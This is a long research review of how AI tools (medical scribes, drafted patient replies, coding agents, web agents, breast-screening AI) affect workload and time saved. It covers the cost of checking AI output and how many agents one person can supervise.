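The best recent review is *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* (Gong, Bang and Lee, August 2026). Clinicians rated time pressure and effort significantly lower when they used scribes. Mental demand and documentation time also fell, but not significantly. Each of these four averages is from only two studies, and nearly all the clinicians were volunteers who had adopted the tools early. Gong and colleagues still rate the evidence that scribes reduce workload as moderately certain.

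However, their summary overstates the size of the effect. They write that the studies consistently showed drops of 24 to 40 points on the NASA-TLX, but the top of that range appears to be the DAX result from UCLA, which is 39.9 points out of 400, or about 10 on the usual 100-point scale. Another meta-analysis, cited in *Beyond Time Saved*, found that documentation workload fell by 0.71 standard deviations across 14 studies, but the results varied considerably and the studies were generally of low quality.

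Not all medical AI lowers workload. Gong and colleagues also describe a study of software that marks suspicious areas on prostate scans, in which radiologists' workload ratings did not change and their reading time rose from 15.7 to 23.1 minutes. In another study, a sepsis alert raised emergency staff's NASA-TLX scores from 43 to 57. Both tools gave clinicians something extra to consider, whereas a scribe removes most of a job they already had. Similarly, the air traffic tool that solved conflicts saved more work than the one that listed them.

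### Why the relief exceeds the minutes

Some clinicians overestimate how much time AI scribes save. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, a pilot with 79 physicians, logs showed that heavy users spent 13.6 fewer minutes a day writing notes, or a little over an hour in a five-day week. Most participants reported saving hours a week on records outside clinic, though the figures aren't exactly comparable because the survey covered all participants. TechTarget reported a similar gap among hospital doctors with AI-drafted discharge summaries. Nearly a third thought they saved more than 15 minutes per summary, but the measured average was 2.9 minutes, which was not statistically significant.

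Expectation could account for part of the relief. Most of the doctors in these studies had volunteered; UCLA recruited through department-wide emails and referrals from leaders. Doctors who signed up hoping a scribe would help may well report that it did. Randomisation makes the groups similar at the start, but researchers can't hide from doctors whether they got the scribe or missed out.

A second UCLA trial supports this explanation. UCLA's trial registration, *Epic Generative Artificial Intelligence Chart Summarization Tool*, describes a randomised trial of software that summarises a patient's past records, with 284 outpatient physicians over 90 days. According to Yesil Science's *Clinicians reject AI tool despite lower burnout* (2026), physicians with the tool looked at only 14.2 per cent of its summaries and saved 1.2 seconds per charting encounter. More than half had concerns about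 inaccuracies or other limitations. Yet their task load fell by 27.4 points out of 400 compared with the control group, and their burnout scores improved.

That is about three quarters of the relief that physicians reported with the scribes, even though they mostly ignored this tool. They may have used its summaries for the few patients whose records were hardest to read, where a little help could matter a lot. More probably, some of the improvement came from being in the group that got the new tool. If so, some of the relief attributed to scribes also came from being in the group that got them.

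There is also good reason to think the relief is real. A clinician who types during a visit is composing while listening and talking. If Yeh and Wickens are right that coordinating several tasks makes work feel harder, removing the composing should lower workload ratings more than it lowers time spent. A log can't capture this, because a minute of typing counts the same whether or not a patient is talking.

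The best evidence for this explanation comes from trained observers rather than the clinicians' own reports. *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients* (Tan, 2026) reports on 169 observed consultations by nine clinicians in Singapore, with and without a scribe. Clinicians spent 4.5 minutes per consultation on documentation with the scribe and 5.3 without. They looked at the patient for 77.1 per cent of the consultation with the scribe, up from 69.6 per cent. Consultations were no shorter. The sample was small, and the nine clinicians were experienced users who knew they were being watched. But attending to the patient is in effect the clinician's second task, and they spent a larger share of the consultation looking at the patient when they used the scribe.

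Finishing notes sooner may also ease workload, since clinicians have to keep unfinished notes in mind. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* found that clinicians across 14 emergency departments completed notes 3.4 hours earlier for patients they admitted and 6.0 hours earlier for those they sent home.

None of these studies gave clinicians an unrelated second task such as the DRT, so they don't show how much spare capacity a scribe leaves. The randomised trials support the view that scribes reduce perceived workload, but probably by less than the before-and-after surveys suggest. Rebecca Mishuris, the *JAMA* study's senior author, says in Healthcare in Europe's *Do AI scribes prevent clinician burnout?* that the modest time savings are unlikely to fully explain the changes in burnout.

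### Errors in the drafts

Clinicians can also feel relieved because they have stopped checking carefully, so the number of errors in the drafts matters. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) made the most detailed count in *One note in three*, running the same 142 consultations through three commercial scribes. Some consultations were recorded encounters, many with actors as patients, and the others were scenarios the researchers wrote. AI models searched the 565 notes for possible errors, then tried in two further reviews to refute each one that seemed important. At least one of these errors survived in 31.3 per cent of the notes. Doctors who checked samples blind upheld 32 of 33 of these findings.

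Many of the errors concerned allergies and medication. Some notes contained an invented name or date, perhaps because the researchers gave the products no patient record. Excluding invented names and dates, 24.8 per cent of notes still had a failure. Two of the three products recorded a physical examination for telephone consultations. In one such consultation, the clinician had said aloud that an examination was impossible, but the note described the patient's rash under examination findings.

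The measured error rate depends heavily on how strict the reviewer is. When Fox and colleagues replaced strict instructions with lenient ones, keeping the model and evidence the same, the reviewer confirmed 79.0 per cent of suspected errors instead of 9.3 per cent. Between 28 and 97 per cent of a sample of notes contained an error, depending on the standard. A difference between two products' published error rates may therefore reflect a difference in how strictly they were reviewed.

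Doctors' own notes contain errors too, so they are the relevant comparison for AI notes. Fox and colleagues cite two such comparisons, in which the AI notes seem to have been worse. A scribe vendor found invented content in 31 per cent of its AI notes and 20 per cent of physicians' notes for the same visits. In a test of 11 scribe products against 18 human note-takers, blinded raters scored the AI notes lower on every measure of quality.

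Some mistakes are easy to catch. In a Dutch-speaking cardiology clinic described in *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, the scribe turned the drug pantoprazole into *plantenzorg* ("plant care") and nebivolol, a heart drug, into a statement that the patient was having no fun. A draft that advised the patient to "continue chemotherapy" was more dangerous because it read like a normal line in a note, though cardiologists would not normally give that advice.

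Omissions are probably harder to catch, since the reader has to remember what should be there. They made up 54 to 86 per cent of the errors in four earlier audits that Fox and colleagues compare, but only 23.1 per cent in their own audit. People who supervised automated displays in the 2019 experiment had the same difficulty with faults that the machine failed to report.

### Whether clinicians check what they sign

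Clinicians disagree about how much editing drafts need. The 79 physicians in the pilot said that 84 per cent of notes needed changes to less than a quarter of the text. In *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (2025), some physicians said drafts needed only minor editing, while others described extensive editing as a burden. They complained of drafts that confused names, misgendered patients or mixed up speakers when several people attended a visit.

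Physicians can find errors in scribe-drafted notes when asked to look for them. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 physicians rated 356 of the 7,545 notes they had drafted with a scribe. Fox and colleagues report that the physicians found accidental omissions in 18 per cent of the rated notes, close to the 15.4 per cent in the researchers' own audit. But the physicians had a form that listed the types of error to look for, and they filled it in for fewer than one note in twenty, so the results don't show what clinicians catch at the end of a long clinic.

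*Evaluation of an AI Medical Scribe After 236,153 Notes* (Sanmark, Vartiainen and colleagues, 2026) uses a survey and records of how clinicians edited their drafts. Such records can cover far more notes than an audit, but they don't settle the matter either, because a draft that nobody changed may have been correct or may have gone unread.

The physicians in the UCLA trial said they noticed clinically significant inaccuracies "occasionally". Serious errors may have been only occasional, or the physicians may have missed some, and the trial's results are consistent with both. Gong and colleagues found that none of the 21 studies they reviewed used a validated instrument to measure either the burden of checking or how far clinicians relied on the AI without checking.

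The small time savings are weak evidence that clinicians read the drafts. The heaviest users in the *JAMA* study saved 16 per cent of their documentation time, and someone who signed every draft unread should save far more. But documentation includes work that a scribe doesn't do, and a clinician could spend the remaining time improving the wording without noticing a missing allergy. As with other automated systems, planting errors in the drafts would show how closely clinicians read them.

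### Drafted replies to patients' messages

AI can also draft replies to messages that patients send through a clinic's website or app, but the case that this saves time is weaker than it is for notes. In an early study, from 2024, physicians spent more time reading when the system offered them drafts, because they had to read the draft as well as the patient's message. *GenAI-enabled EHRs match human clinicians in messaging, new study shows*, by Andrea Fox, describes research at NYU Langone Health in which AI replies were accurate but long-winded and more complex than those of human staff.

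Perceived workload nevertheless fell in a 2024 study covered by Gong and colleagues' review, in which OpenAI's GPT-4 drafted replies for 162 physicians for five weeks. Their task-load score fell from 61.3 to 47.3 and they reported less exhaustion, although they used only about 20 per cent of the drafts. As with the chart summaries, people felt relief from a tool they mostly left unused. The study had no control group.

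Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026) reports a Dartmouth-led analysis of more than 146,000 primary care conversations. The drafted replies often lacked clinical context and needed editing, so they could add to a clinician's work.

Drafted replies take more work to check than drafted notes. A visit note mostly records a conversation the clinician has just had, so they can check much of it from memory. A reply gives new advice, so the clinician may have to open the patient's record and decide what to say in order to check it, which is most of the work of writing a reply. Replies can also be short, so a draft saves less typing.

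### More visits or other work

In the *JAMA* study, the time saved on notes went mostly to other work rather than to rest or more patients. Adopters saw 0.49 more patients a week than they would have without a scribe. For those who used the scribe in at least half of their visits, the increase was one patient a week. The extra billing came to about $167 a month per adopter.

The increase in visits is relative to colleagues. In the unadjusted averages, adopters' weekly visits fell from 28.2 to 26.8, while their colleagues' fell from 26.3 to 24.5. The scribes seem to have made the decline smaller, and few clinicians would have noticed seeing extra patients.

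Documentation time fell slightly more than total time in the record system, which suggests that clinicians used some of the saved time for other tasks there. Lisa Rotenstein, who led the study, is quoted in Becker's Physician Leadership's *How much are AI scribes actually cutting down EHR time?* as saying that they were probably answering messages, reviewing charts and corresponding with colleagues, though the study didn't track this directly. In Singapore, total time per patient was about the same with and without the scribe, so the saved time went into talking with the patient.

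One programme suggests that more of the freed time can become billable work. A Massachusetts health system had AI draft the notes and a remote scribe review and finish them, which relieved clinicians of much of the checking as well as the drafting. I.M. Matters' *Ambient documentation appears to reduce clinician workload* (2025) reports that the billing productivity of the 66 clinicians who volunteered was 12.1 per cent higher by day 50. Their after-hours work was 32.1 per cent above its starting level at day 10 but 41.7 per cent below it by day 50, so a two-week trial would have shown the opposite effect on workload. The higher billing may not reflect more visits, because a fuller note can justify a higher charge for the same visit.

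None of the five centres in the *JAMA* study required clinicians to book more patients in return for a scribe, so the extra half-visit a week occurred when clinicians were largely free to decide how to use the time. A health system that raised its booking targets to pay for the software could get a different result.

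## Checking the output of AI systems compared with doing the work

Clinicians can check most of an AI-drafted note from memory because they were in the room with the patient. Few other people who check AI output can rely on memory in this way. A programmer reading an AI agent's code has to work out what the code is supposed to do, and how, before judging whether it works.

Someone checking AI output can go back over a difficult passage, unlike someone monitoring a process, but did not do the thinking behind it. According to *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026), a paper on AI-assisted research, the checker has to form a picture of what the analysis should be, trace each step against it, and decide whether each departure is a harmless variant or a real error. People who do the analysis themselves also need this understanding, but they build it while producing the analysis, whereas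 a checker has to build it in a separate pass. Judging whether a statistical method suits the data takes the same knowledge as choosing the method.

### When checking saves time

Suppose a task takes M minutes by hand. With an AI system, the person spends A minutes asking for the output and C minutes checking it, and a share p of the outputs need a repair that takes R minutes. The system saves time if

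A + C + p × R < M

Take a 30-minute task that takes 3 minutes to ask for and 10 to check. If 30 per cent of outputs need a 20-minute repair, repairs add 6 minutes on average. The total is 3 + 10 + 6 = 19 minutes, a saving of 11. If checking takes 15 minutes and 60 per cent of outputs need the repair, the total is 3 + 15 + 12 = 30 minutes, and the person saves nothing. (The rule leaves out waiting for the output, which matters only if the person can't do anything else meanwhile.)

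The rule also limits the speedup. Someone who spends 13 minutes asking the system and checking its output can do the 30-minute task at most 2.3 times as fast, even if the system never makes a mistake.

For *GDPval*, an OpenAI benchmark, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had experts do realistic tasks from their own occupations. Other professionals then compared the experts' work with output from AI models, without knowing which was which. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, worked out what the results imply for time saved. Experts took 404 minutes on average to do a task, and a review took 109 minutes. GPT-5 produced a draft in about 4.5 minutes, and reviewers preferred it to the expert's work 39 per cent of the time.

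If the expert had to redo the remaining 61% of drafts from scratch, working with GPT-5 would be 404/(4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404) = 1.12 times as fast as working alone. If none of those drafts needed repair, it would be 3.56 times as fast. OpenAI's announcement said that models could do the tasks roughly 100 times faster than experts, a figure that counts the model's time but not the reviewer's.

Newer models write better drafts, which moves experts up this range, but working more than 3.6 times as fast would require faster reviewing. If three quarters of drafts were good enough and the expert redid the rest, the work would go 1.9 times as fast. The 109 minutes is only a proxy for checking time, because it comes from graders who were comparing pieces of work for a benchmark. Someone checking a single draft for their own use might be quicker, or slower if the work would carry their name.

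Current models' output still often needs repair when judged by a strict standard. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, reported that the best model, GPT-6 Astra, met all the experts' criteria on 33.2 per cent of questions about long professional documents. If two thirds of outputs needed the 20-minute repair in the example above, the total would be about 26 minutes, and AI would save almost no time. But many of the failures may be a single missing detail, because an output fails if it misses any criterion. If each repair took 5 minutes, the total would be about 16 minutes.

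### Errors that the checker misses

The break-even rule assumes that the checker finds every error. If some get through, whoever deals with them later does extra work that isn't recorded on the checker's timesheet. Lijo therefore compares the minutes saved with the extra errors let through.

Lijo applies this to an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who deliberately gave consultants a task that GPT-4 did badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes and got the right answer 84.5 per cent of the time. Those with GPT-4 and some training in prompting took 26.2 minutes and were right 60.0 per cent of the time. They saved 11.5 minutes per task but gave 24.5 more wrong answers per hundred tasks. So GPT-4 was worth using only if a wrong answer took less than 11.5/0.245 = 47 minutes to correct later.

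The experiment used GPT-4, which is far behind current models, so it doesn't show how often current models are wrong. On a task that GPT-4 did well, consultants using it worked faster and did better work. In an earlier writing experiment by Noy and Zhang (2023), which Lijo cites, people with AI took 40 per cent less time and got grades 18 per cent higher. Assistance can also improve work while slowing it down. In a study by Goh and colleagues (2025), physicians who used a chatbot to reason through cases scored 6.5 per cent higher but took about two minutes longer per case.

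### Programmers who were slower and thought they were faster

The best-known trial of AI tools for programmers found that the tools slowed them down (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). METR, a group that evaluates AI models, had 16 developers do 246 tasks, averaging two hours each, on large software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. A simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

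Tasks took the developers 19 per cent longer when they could use AI. They had expected AI to cut the time by 24 per cent, and afterwards believed it had done so by 20 per cent.

Reading AI output accounts for only part of the extra time. In screen recordings, developers spent about 9 per cent of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and 4 per cent waiting for it. They accepted fewer than 44 per cent of the tool's suggestions, so for most suggestions they spent time asking and checking, then had to try again or write the code themselves. They also knew their projects so well that they could do the work quickly by hand, which made it hard for any tool to speed them up. Becker and colleagues found some evidence that AI slowed developers more on the kinds of task they knew best.

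AI may have made the work in this trial easier even though it took longer. One developer said that working with AI "felt like less effort", and another hadn't really thought about some of the problems, but a third noticed no difference. After the study, 69 per cent of the developers kept using Cursor. It is reasonable to prefer an easier two hours to a harder hour and forty minutes, but the trial didn't measure workload, so it can't show whether the developers got that trade. White and colleagues' students, by contrast, found the work no easier or harder with a chatbot, but their responses to a buzzer suggested that they had less spare capacity.

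The slowdown result is now out of date. METR (2026) repeated the experiment from August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten people from the original trial took 18 per cent less time with AI, and 47 new recruits took 4 per cent less, though both confidence intervals included zero. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a 6 per cent speed-up across the whole sample, and 12 per cent on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially.

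These figures probably understate the savings. Between 30 and 50 per cent of the developers told METR that they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Others declined to take part, and those who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

Estimates from inside AI organisations are much higher and harder to trust. METR (2026) separately analysed 5,305 transcripts from seven of its own staff and estimated that they did tasks 1.5 to 13 times as fast with Claude Code, an AI coding agent, as an experienced engineer would without AI. An AI model estimated the time without AI, and the researcher who did the analysis thinks the true gains were substantially lower.

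Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that this implies at least a doubling of researchers' output, though some colleagues disagree. The calculation assumes that each line of the new code is as good as a line of the old, which depends partly on how well somebody checked it.

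### More code to review

On most software projects, another developer reviews each change before it is added to the code. According to *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026), developers spend 10 to 15 per cent of their time on these reviews. If AI tools doubled the number of changes and each took as long to review as before, reviewing would take 20 to 30 per cent of their time.

*Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-written software, cites data that the company Faros AI collected from 22,000 developers. By May 2026, individual developers were still getting more done with AI, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per change had all grown several times faster than their output. These changes happened as teams adopted AI, which is weaker evidence that AI caused them than a randomised trial would provide.

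*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) reports a survey of about 200 developers, 69 per cent of whom agreed that line-by-line review could not keep pace with the code that agents produce. Just over half had difficulty reviewing large changes, and a similar share found it hard to spot problems in code that looked plausible. Only 2 per cent said reviewing was generally not challenging.

Reviewers also say they want more proof before approving AI code. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, asked 239 practitioners the same questions about changes written mainly by people and mainly by AI. Sixty-one per cent said they needed more evidence for AI changes, and 44 per cent would block an AI change if they still had doubts, compared with 19 per cent for a colleague's. They also said they were more likely to run the AI's code themselves, or to rewrite part of the logic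 to see whether the result matched. Rewriting is a good check, but it brings the reviewer much closer to doing the work.

Reviewers may not check work the way they say they do. Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept revisions to code. Telling them that AI had written a revision made no clear difference to their decisions. They accepted more of the incorrect revisions when the code was more complex and careful checking would have taken longer.

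AI systems can do some of the reviewing. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) reports a test on real code changes with known bugs. In its five most serious comments, the best AI reviewer caught 79.6 per cent of the bugs that people had found before the change went in, and 64.2 per cent of those they found only afterwards. The second figure is impressive because those bugs had already got past whatever review the project did. But the AI reviewer missed more when changes were large, and a person still has to read its comments and decide which are right.

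### Finding errors in what an agent did

An agent that looks things up on the web usually keeps a record, called a trace, of its plan, each action and the pages it visited. A user can read the trace instead of watching the agent. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well this works with Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm.

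One task in the first study was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. Most often, the agent couldn't find the child's price and estimated it, and only half the people affected noticed.

The researchers then tried different summaries of the trace. With a flowchart of the agent's steps, people identified 39 per cent of wrong answers. With a checklist of what the answer had to satisfy and what the agent had assumed, they identified 65 per cent but took about a third longer overall. The tasks differed between the designs, so the comparison is rough. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable, but an agent can follow a sensible plan and still get the answer wrong by misreading a price.

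The final study compared the original display with a new one built around the checklist. People judged 77 per cent of answers correctly with the new display and 73 per cent with the old, and took 221 seconds compared with 233. The published averages imply that they accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, so the whole improvement came from two correct answers that people had rejected with the old display. When they accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident with the new display (4.8 on a seven-point scale) than with the old (3.6).

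Many of the participants checked the agent's answer by redoing the task in the browser. C in the break-even rule then includes most of M, so the agent saves little or no time. Some said they wouldn't do this in everyday life, so outside the laboratory they would probably be faster but miss more errors.

### Breast screening with fewer readings

AI gives programmers and users of web agents something new to read. In breast screening, it can reduce the number of readings, because most organised programmes in Europe have two radiologists read each mammogram. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a meta-analysis, describes three ways to use AI in this process. AI can replace one of the radiologists, sort the mammograms so that some get only one reading, or mark suspicious areas for both radiologists while they read.

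Sorting examinations reduced the amount of reading in MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90 per cent of examinations went to a single radiologist. With the other 10 per cent read twice, every 100 examinations needed about 110 readings instead of 200, a cut of 45 per cent. This is close to the trial's reported 44.3 per cent cut in workload, which apparently counts readings, not how hard the radiologists found them. The radiologists detected 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 under double reading, with the same rate of false positives.

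Using AI in place of the second radiologist also reduces the number of readings, but people still have to settle disagreements. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* tested this on past records of 50,000 women in Britain's National Health Service, with 22 readers settling 8,732 disputed cases. Accuracy was no worse than with two human readers, within a margin set in advance, and the readers had less work overall. They correctly overruled many of the AI's false alarms, but they also overruled it in some cases where cancer was found later.

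When AI marks suspicious areas, radiologists become slightly more accurate but don't save time. *ESR Essentials*, a set of European recommendations, describes a study in which radiologists detected 86 per cent of cancers with AI marks and 83 per cent without them, taking about two and a half minutes per examination either way. The prostate software that Gong and colleagues reviewed made reading take considerably longer. Some programmes have tried AI as a third reader. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a trial that sent mammograms the AI rated as high-risk to a consensus meeting even when neither radiologist had picked them out. This may find more cancers, but it gives radiologists more cases to discuss.

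The savings from removing readings depend on the AI catching what the second radiologist would have caught. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* notes that only one randomised trial has shown higher detection, and that data on cancers that appear between screenings are still pending for every trial.

### What makes output cheap to check

Tests make code easier to check because they run in seconds and don't require anyone to follow the reasoning. But a test covers only what its author thought of, and an agent that writes both the code and the tests can build the same misunderstanding into both. Perhaps for this reason, only 38 per cent of respondents in *From Delegation to Action Approval* reported relying on automated tests to review agents' code. Rahman and colleagues' respondents were also less likely to accept test coverage as enough evidence for an AI change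 than for a human one, and more likely to want to reason through the critical cases themselves.

Links to sources save the checker from having to search for the evidence. Checking a figure against the line of the accounts it came from takes moments, while finding that line in a long filing may take several minutes. But links help only if the checker uses them. Some participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study accepted wrong answers because evidence was on the screen, without looking at all of it.

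Checking work in smaller units also helps, partly because less work is lost when something is wrong. Suppose an agent takes ten steps of 3 minutes each and makes a mistake at step 2. If a person checks only at the end, nine steps have to be redone, which takes 27 minutes. If they also check after step 5, only four steps have to be redone, which takes 12 minutes. If the mistake comes after step 5, the extra check takes time and doesn't save any.

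*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) models when an agent should stop for confirmation, based on how long people take to check, find the mistake, correct it and have the rest redone. In an experiment with 48 people, stopping at these points cut completion time by 13.5 per cent compared with checking only at the end, and 81 per cent of participants preferred it. Checking every step would be too much, and one person in an earlier stage of the study would rather have done the task alone.

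### Better systems and harder errors

A more reliable system may not lead to better work, and Lijo shows why. In Lijo's model, the longer someone checks a faulty draft, the more likely they are to find the error, with diminishing returns. A sensible checker stops when another minute of checking would save less than a minute of later work on average. Suppose finding an error takes 5 minutes on average, repairing it takes 10, and missing it adds 600 minutes of work later. It is then worth checking any system that is wrong more than 5/(600 − 10) = 0.85 per cent of the time. The best checking time is 5 × ln(q/0.0085) minutes, where q is the share of drafts with an error.

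| Drafts with an error | Average time to find an error | Best checking time | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 minutes | 15.8 minutes | 0.85% of drafts |
| 2% | 5 minutes | 4.3 minutes | 0.85% of drafts |
| 0.5% | 5 minutes | None | 0.5% of drafts |
| 2% | 10 minutes | 1.7 minutes | 1.7% of drafts |

When the system's error rate falls from 20 per cent to 2, the checker uses the whole improvement to save time. The work gets faster but no more accurate until the system is so good that checking is no longer worthwhile.

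I added the last row to the table, and I think it shows the most likely future for many kinds of work. Models tend to stop making obvious mistakes first, so the errors that remain look right and take longer to find. If they take twice as long to find, twice as many get through as with the system that was wrong ten times as often. Fewer get through when errors are easier to find, so better tests and sources improve accuracy even when a better model doesn't.

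These results depend on the model's assumptions, including that the checker knows how often the system is wrong. Lijo tested the effect of a wrong estimate by having an AI model check briefs that each contained nine company figures. When Lijo told it that 3 per cent of the briefs contained an error, although the true rate was 30 per cent, it let a wrong figure through in 22.5 per cent of the briefs. When it had the true rate, it let none through. People may behave differently, but they also have to estimate how reliable a system is, and Parasuraman and colleagues' participants seemed to stick to an early impression.

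For some simple tasks, checking every output already looks wasteful. Claude Haiku 5.5, a small Anthropic model, made no errors of its own in 140 of the briefs. Having a stronger model review its drafts took 3.2 times as long as having that model do the task alone, and the review corrected nothing. Lijo had put the time needed to check every figure at 27 minutes and the time lost to a missed error at ten hours, so a full check was worthwhile only if more than 27/600 = 4.5 per cent of drafts contained an error. If each draft counts as a separate test, 140 clean ones give 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is below 2.1 per cent. Lijo concludes that the review was unnecessary at these stakes, but only because someone had counted the errors. A lower acceptable error rate requires a longer count. For the 0.85 per cent threshold in the table, someone would have to check 352 drafts of the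 same kind and find no errors.

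## Supervising several AI agents, and what fills the time saved

While an AI agent works on its own, the person who started it is free to do something else. The break-even rule for checking doesn't count this time. A programmer whose agent works alone for 20 minutes could rest, answer messages or start a second agent. The fifth premise, that the capacity saved is not filled with more work, depends on what people do with those minutes and on who decides how they are used.

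### How many agents one person can run

Robotics researchers have a rule for this. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, call the time a robot can work usefully while its user ignores it "neglect time", and the attention it needs before it can carry on "interaction effort". If both are in minutes, the number of robots one person can keep working, which they call fan-out, is

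neglect time / interaction effort + 1

Suppose an AI agent works alone for 20 minutes and then needs 5 minutes of someone's attention to check the result and give the next instruction. The rule gives 20/5 + 1 = 5 agents. A person with one agent is busy for 5 minutes in every 25 and free for the other 20. With three agents, the free time falls to 10 minutes. With five, there is none, because the first agent finishes its next task just as the person finishes with the fifth agent.

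Each extra agent a person supervises turns some of their free time into output, so the same automation can free 80 per cent of a person's time or none of it. Olsen and Goodrich treat free time and fan-out as two measures of the same saving, and suggest measuring free time with a second task, such as mental arithmetic.

Agents that can work alone for longer don't necessarily let one person run more of them. If an agent's time alone doubles from 20 to 40 minutes, and the time needed to check its work doubles from 5 to 10, the rule gives a fan-out of five in both cases (20/5 + 1 and 40/10 + 1). Fan-out, the number of agents one person can run, rises only if time alone grows proportionally faster than checking time.

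Olsen and Wood tested the rule in *Fan-out* (2004) with simulated robots that searched mazes. They gave each person 18 robots, more than anyone could use, and counted how many were moving on average. The simplest robots stopped at every obstacle, and people kept 1.5 of them moving. The most capable ones planned their own way around nearby obstacles, and people kept 5.1 moving, or 9.1 when the maze had fewer obstacles. Using the rule, Olsen and Wood calculated that each type of robot needed about the same amount of attention, as expected with identical controls.

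The people in these tests competed for cash prizes. In earlier tests without prizes, many people ran fewer robots than they could easily have managed. Olsen and Wood considered this a distortion and added the prizes to remove it. This behavior also bears on the fifth premise, because people left spare capacity unused until they had a reason to use it.

### Why the real number is lower

The rule treats the attention each agent needs as fixed, but that attention grows with the number of agents. The person has to work out which agent needs help next, then remember what it was doing. Olsen and Wood's figures imply that people spent 40 per cent more effort on each robot when they ran 4.4 slow robots than when they ran 1.6 fast ones. The same increase would raise the 5 minutes in the example to 7 and cut the number of agents from five to just under four.

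Agents also have to wait. The rule assumes that they need attention one after another, but two may finish together, or one may get stuck without anyone noticing. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, found that unnoticed delays cut the number of vehicles an operator could handle by 36 per cent, even under management by exception, which should have reduced the other delays. A cut of that size would reduce five agents to about three. Donmez, Nehme and Cummings (2010), in *Modeling Workload Impact*, found that vehicles wait longer when the operator is busier, so the delays are worst for someone already near the limit. A waiting drone may be in danger, whereas a waiting coding agent usually only delays the work.

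How long people leave an agent alone depends on how long they think it can work unaided. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the time a robot can manage by itself from the user's estimate of that time. It found that the two most common fan-out models overestimate how many robots a person can run, and that the error grows as the user's estimate becomes less accurate. If an agent can work alone for 20 minutes but its user checks it every 10, and each check takes 5 minutes, the user can run only three such agents.

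Sometimes the work limits how many agents a person can usefully supervise. Two robots are enough to reach two targets, and two agents are enough for a project that divides into only two independent parts. The supervisor then keeps some free time, because a third agent would have nothing useful to do.

### One pilot, seventy-six drones

The number of machines matters much less if none of them needs individual attention. In *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (Adams, Sanchez and colleagues, 2024), six pilots from the drone delivery company Wing supervised simulated flights around Dallas, with about 29 drones in the air in one session and 76 in another. Their overall workload, estimated from wearable sensors, did not differ significantly between the sessions and generally stayed in the normal range.

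Adams and colleagues say this debunks the theory that more drones make pilots perform worse, but that claim is too strong for their study. It had six pilots, was run jointly with the company, and gave every pilot the busier session second, when they had more practice. Still, the result makes sense for this job, because the drones flew themselves and the pilots watched for other aircraft and bad weather, which takes about the same effort however many drones are flying.

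A different weakness of such a job is that one event can affect every drone at once. Near the end of each session, the weather report changed and the pilots were supposed to pause all flights. A few still hadn't when the researchers asked about the system's status more than two minutes later, probably because they hadn't noticed the change.

Workload also depends on how many machines the person was watching just before. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people seven-second clips of up to 24 simulated drones. One drone vanished in each clip, and people had to name its colour and rate their workload. Compared with clips where the number of drones had stayed the same, people tended to rate clips as harder when the number had just fallen slightly, and as no harder or even easier when it had just risen slightly. The pattern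 disappeared after larger changes. The differences were modest, and watching short clips is very different from supervising agents all day, but the results suggest that someone who drops from five agents to four may not feel the relief at once.

### How many agents people actually run

Most people who use coding agents run one at a time. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) analysed use of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, in a week in June 2026. About 64 per cent of individual customers and 67 per cent of users in other organisations never had two agents working at once. Among OpenAI's staff, only 11 per cent never ran more than one at once, and 29 per cent ran five or more at once at some point in the week. The staff have unlimited use of the system and colleagues who share tips, so Johnston and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, present them as a preview of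 what others may do when the obstacles are gone. The logs don't measure how tired users were.

The fan-out rule helps explain why most customers ran only one agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of Claude Code, reports that the median stretch of work between a user's instructions lasted about 45 seconds. If the user needs a minute to read the result and reply, the rule gives 45/60 + 1 = 1.75, which isn't enough for two agents. The longest stretches, about one in a thousand, lasted more than 45 minutes, and with 5 minutes of attention each, the rule would allow ten agents. Anthropic's figures end in early 2026, and people have since handed over larger tasks. Johnston and colleagues estimate that the share of individual users who gave Codex at least one task that would take an expert more than eight hours grew nearly tenfold in the first half of the year.

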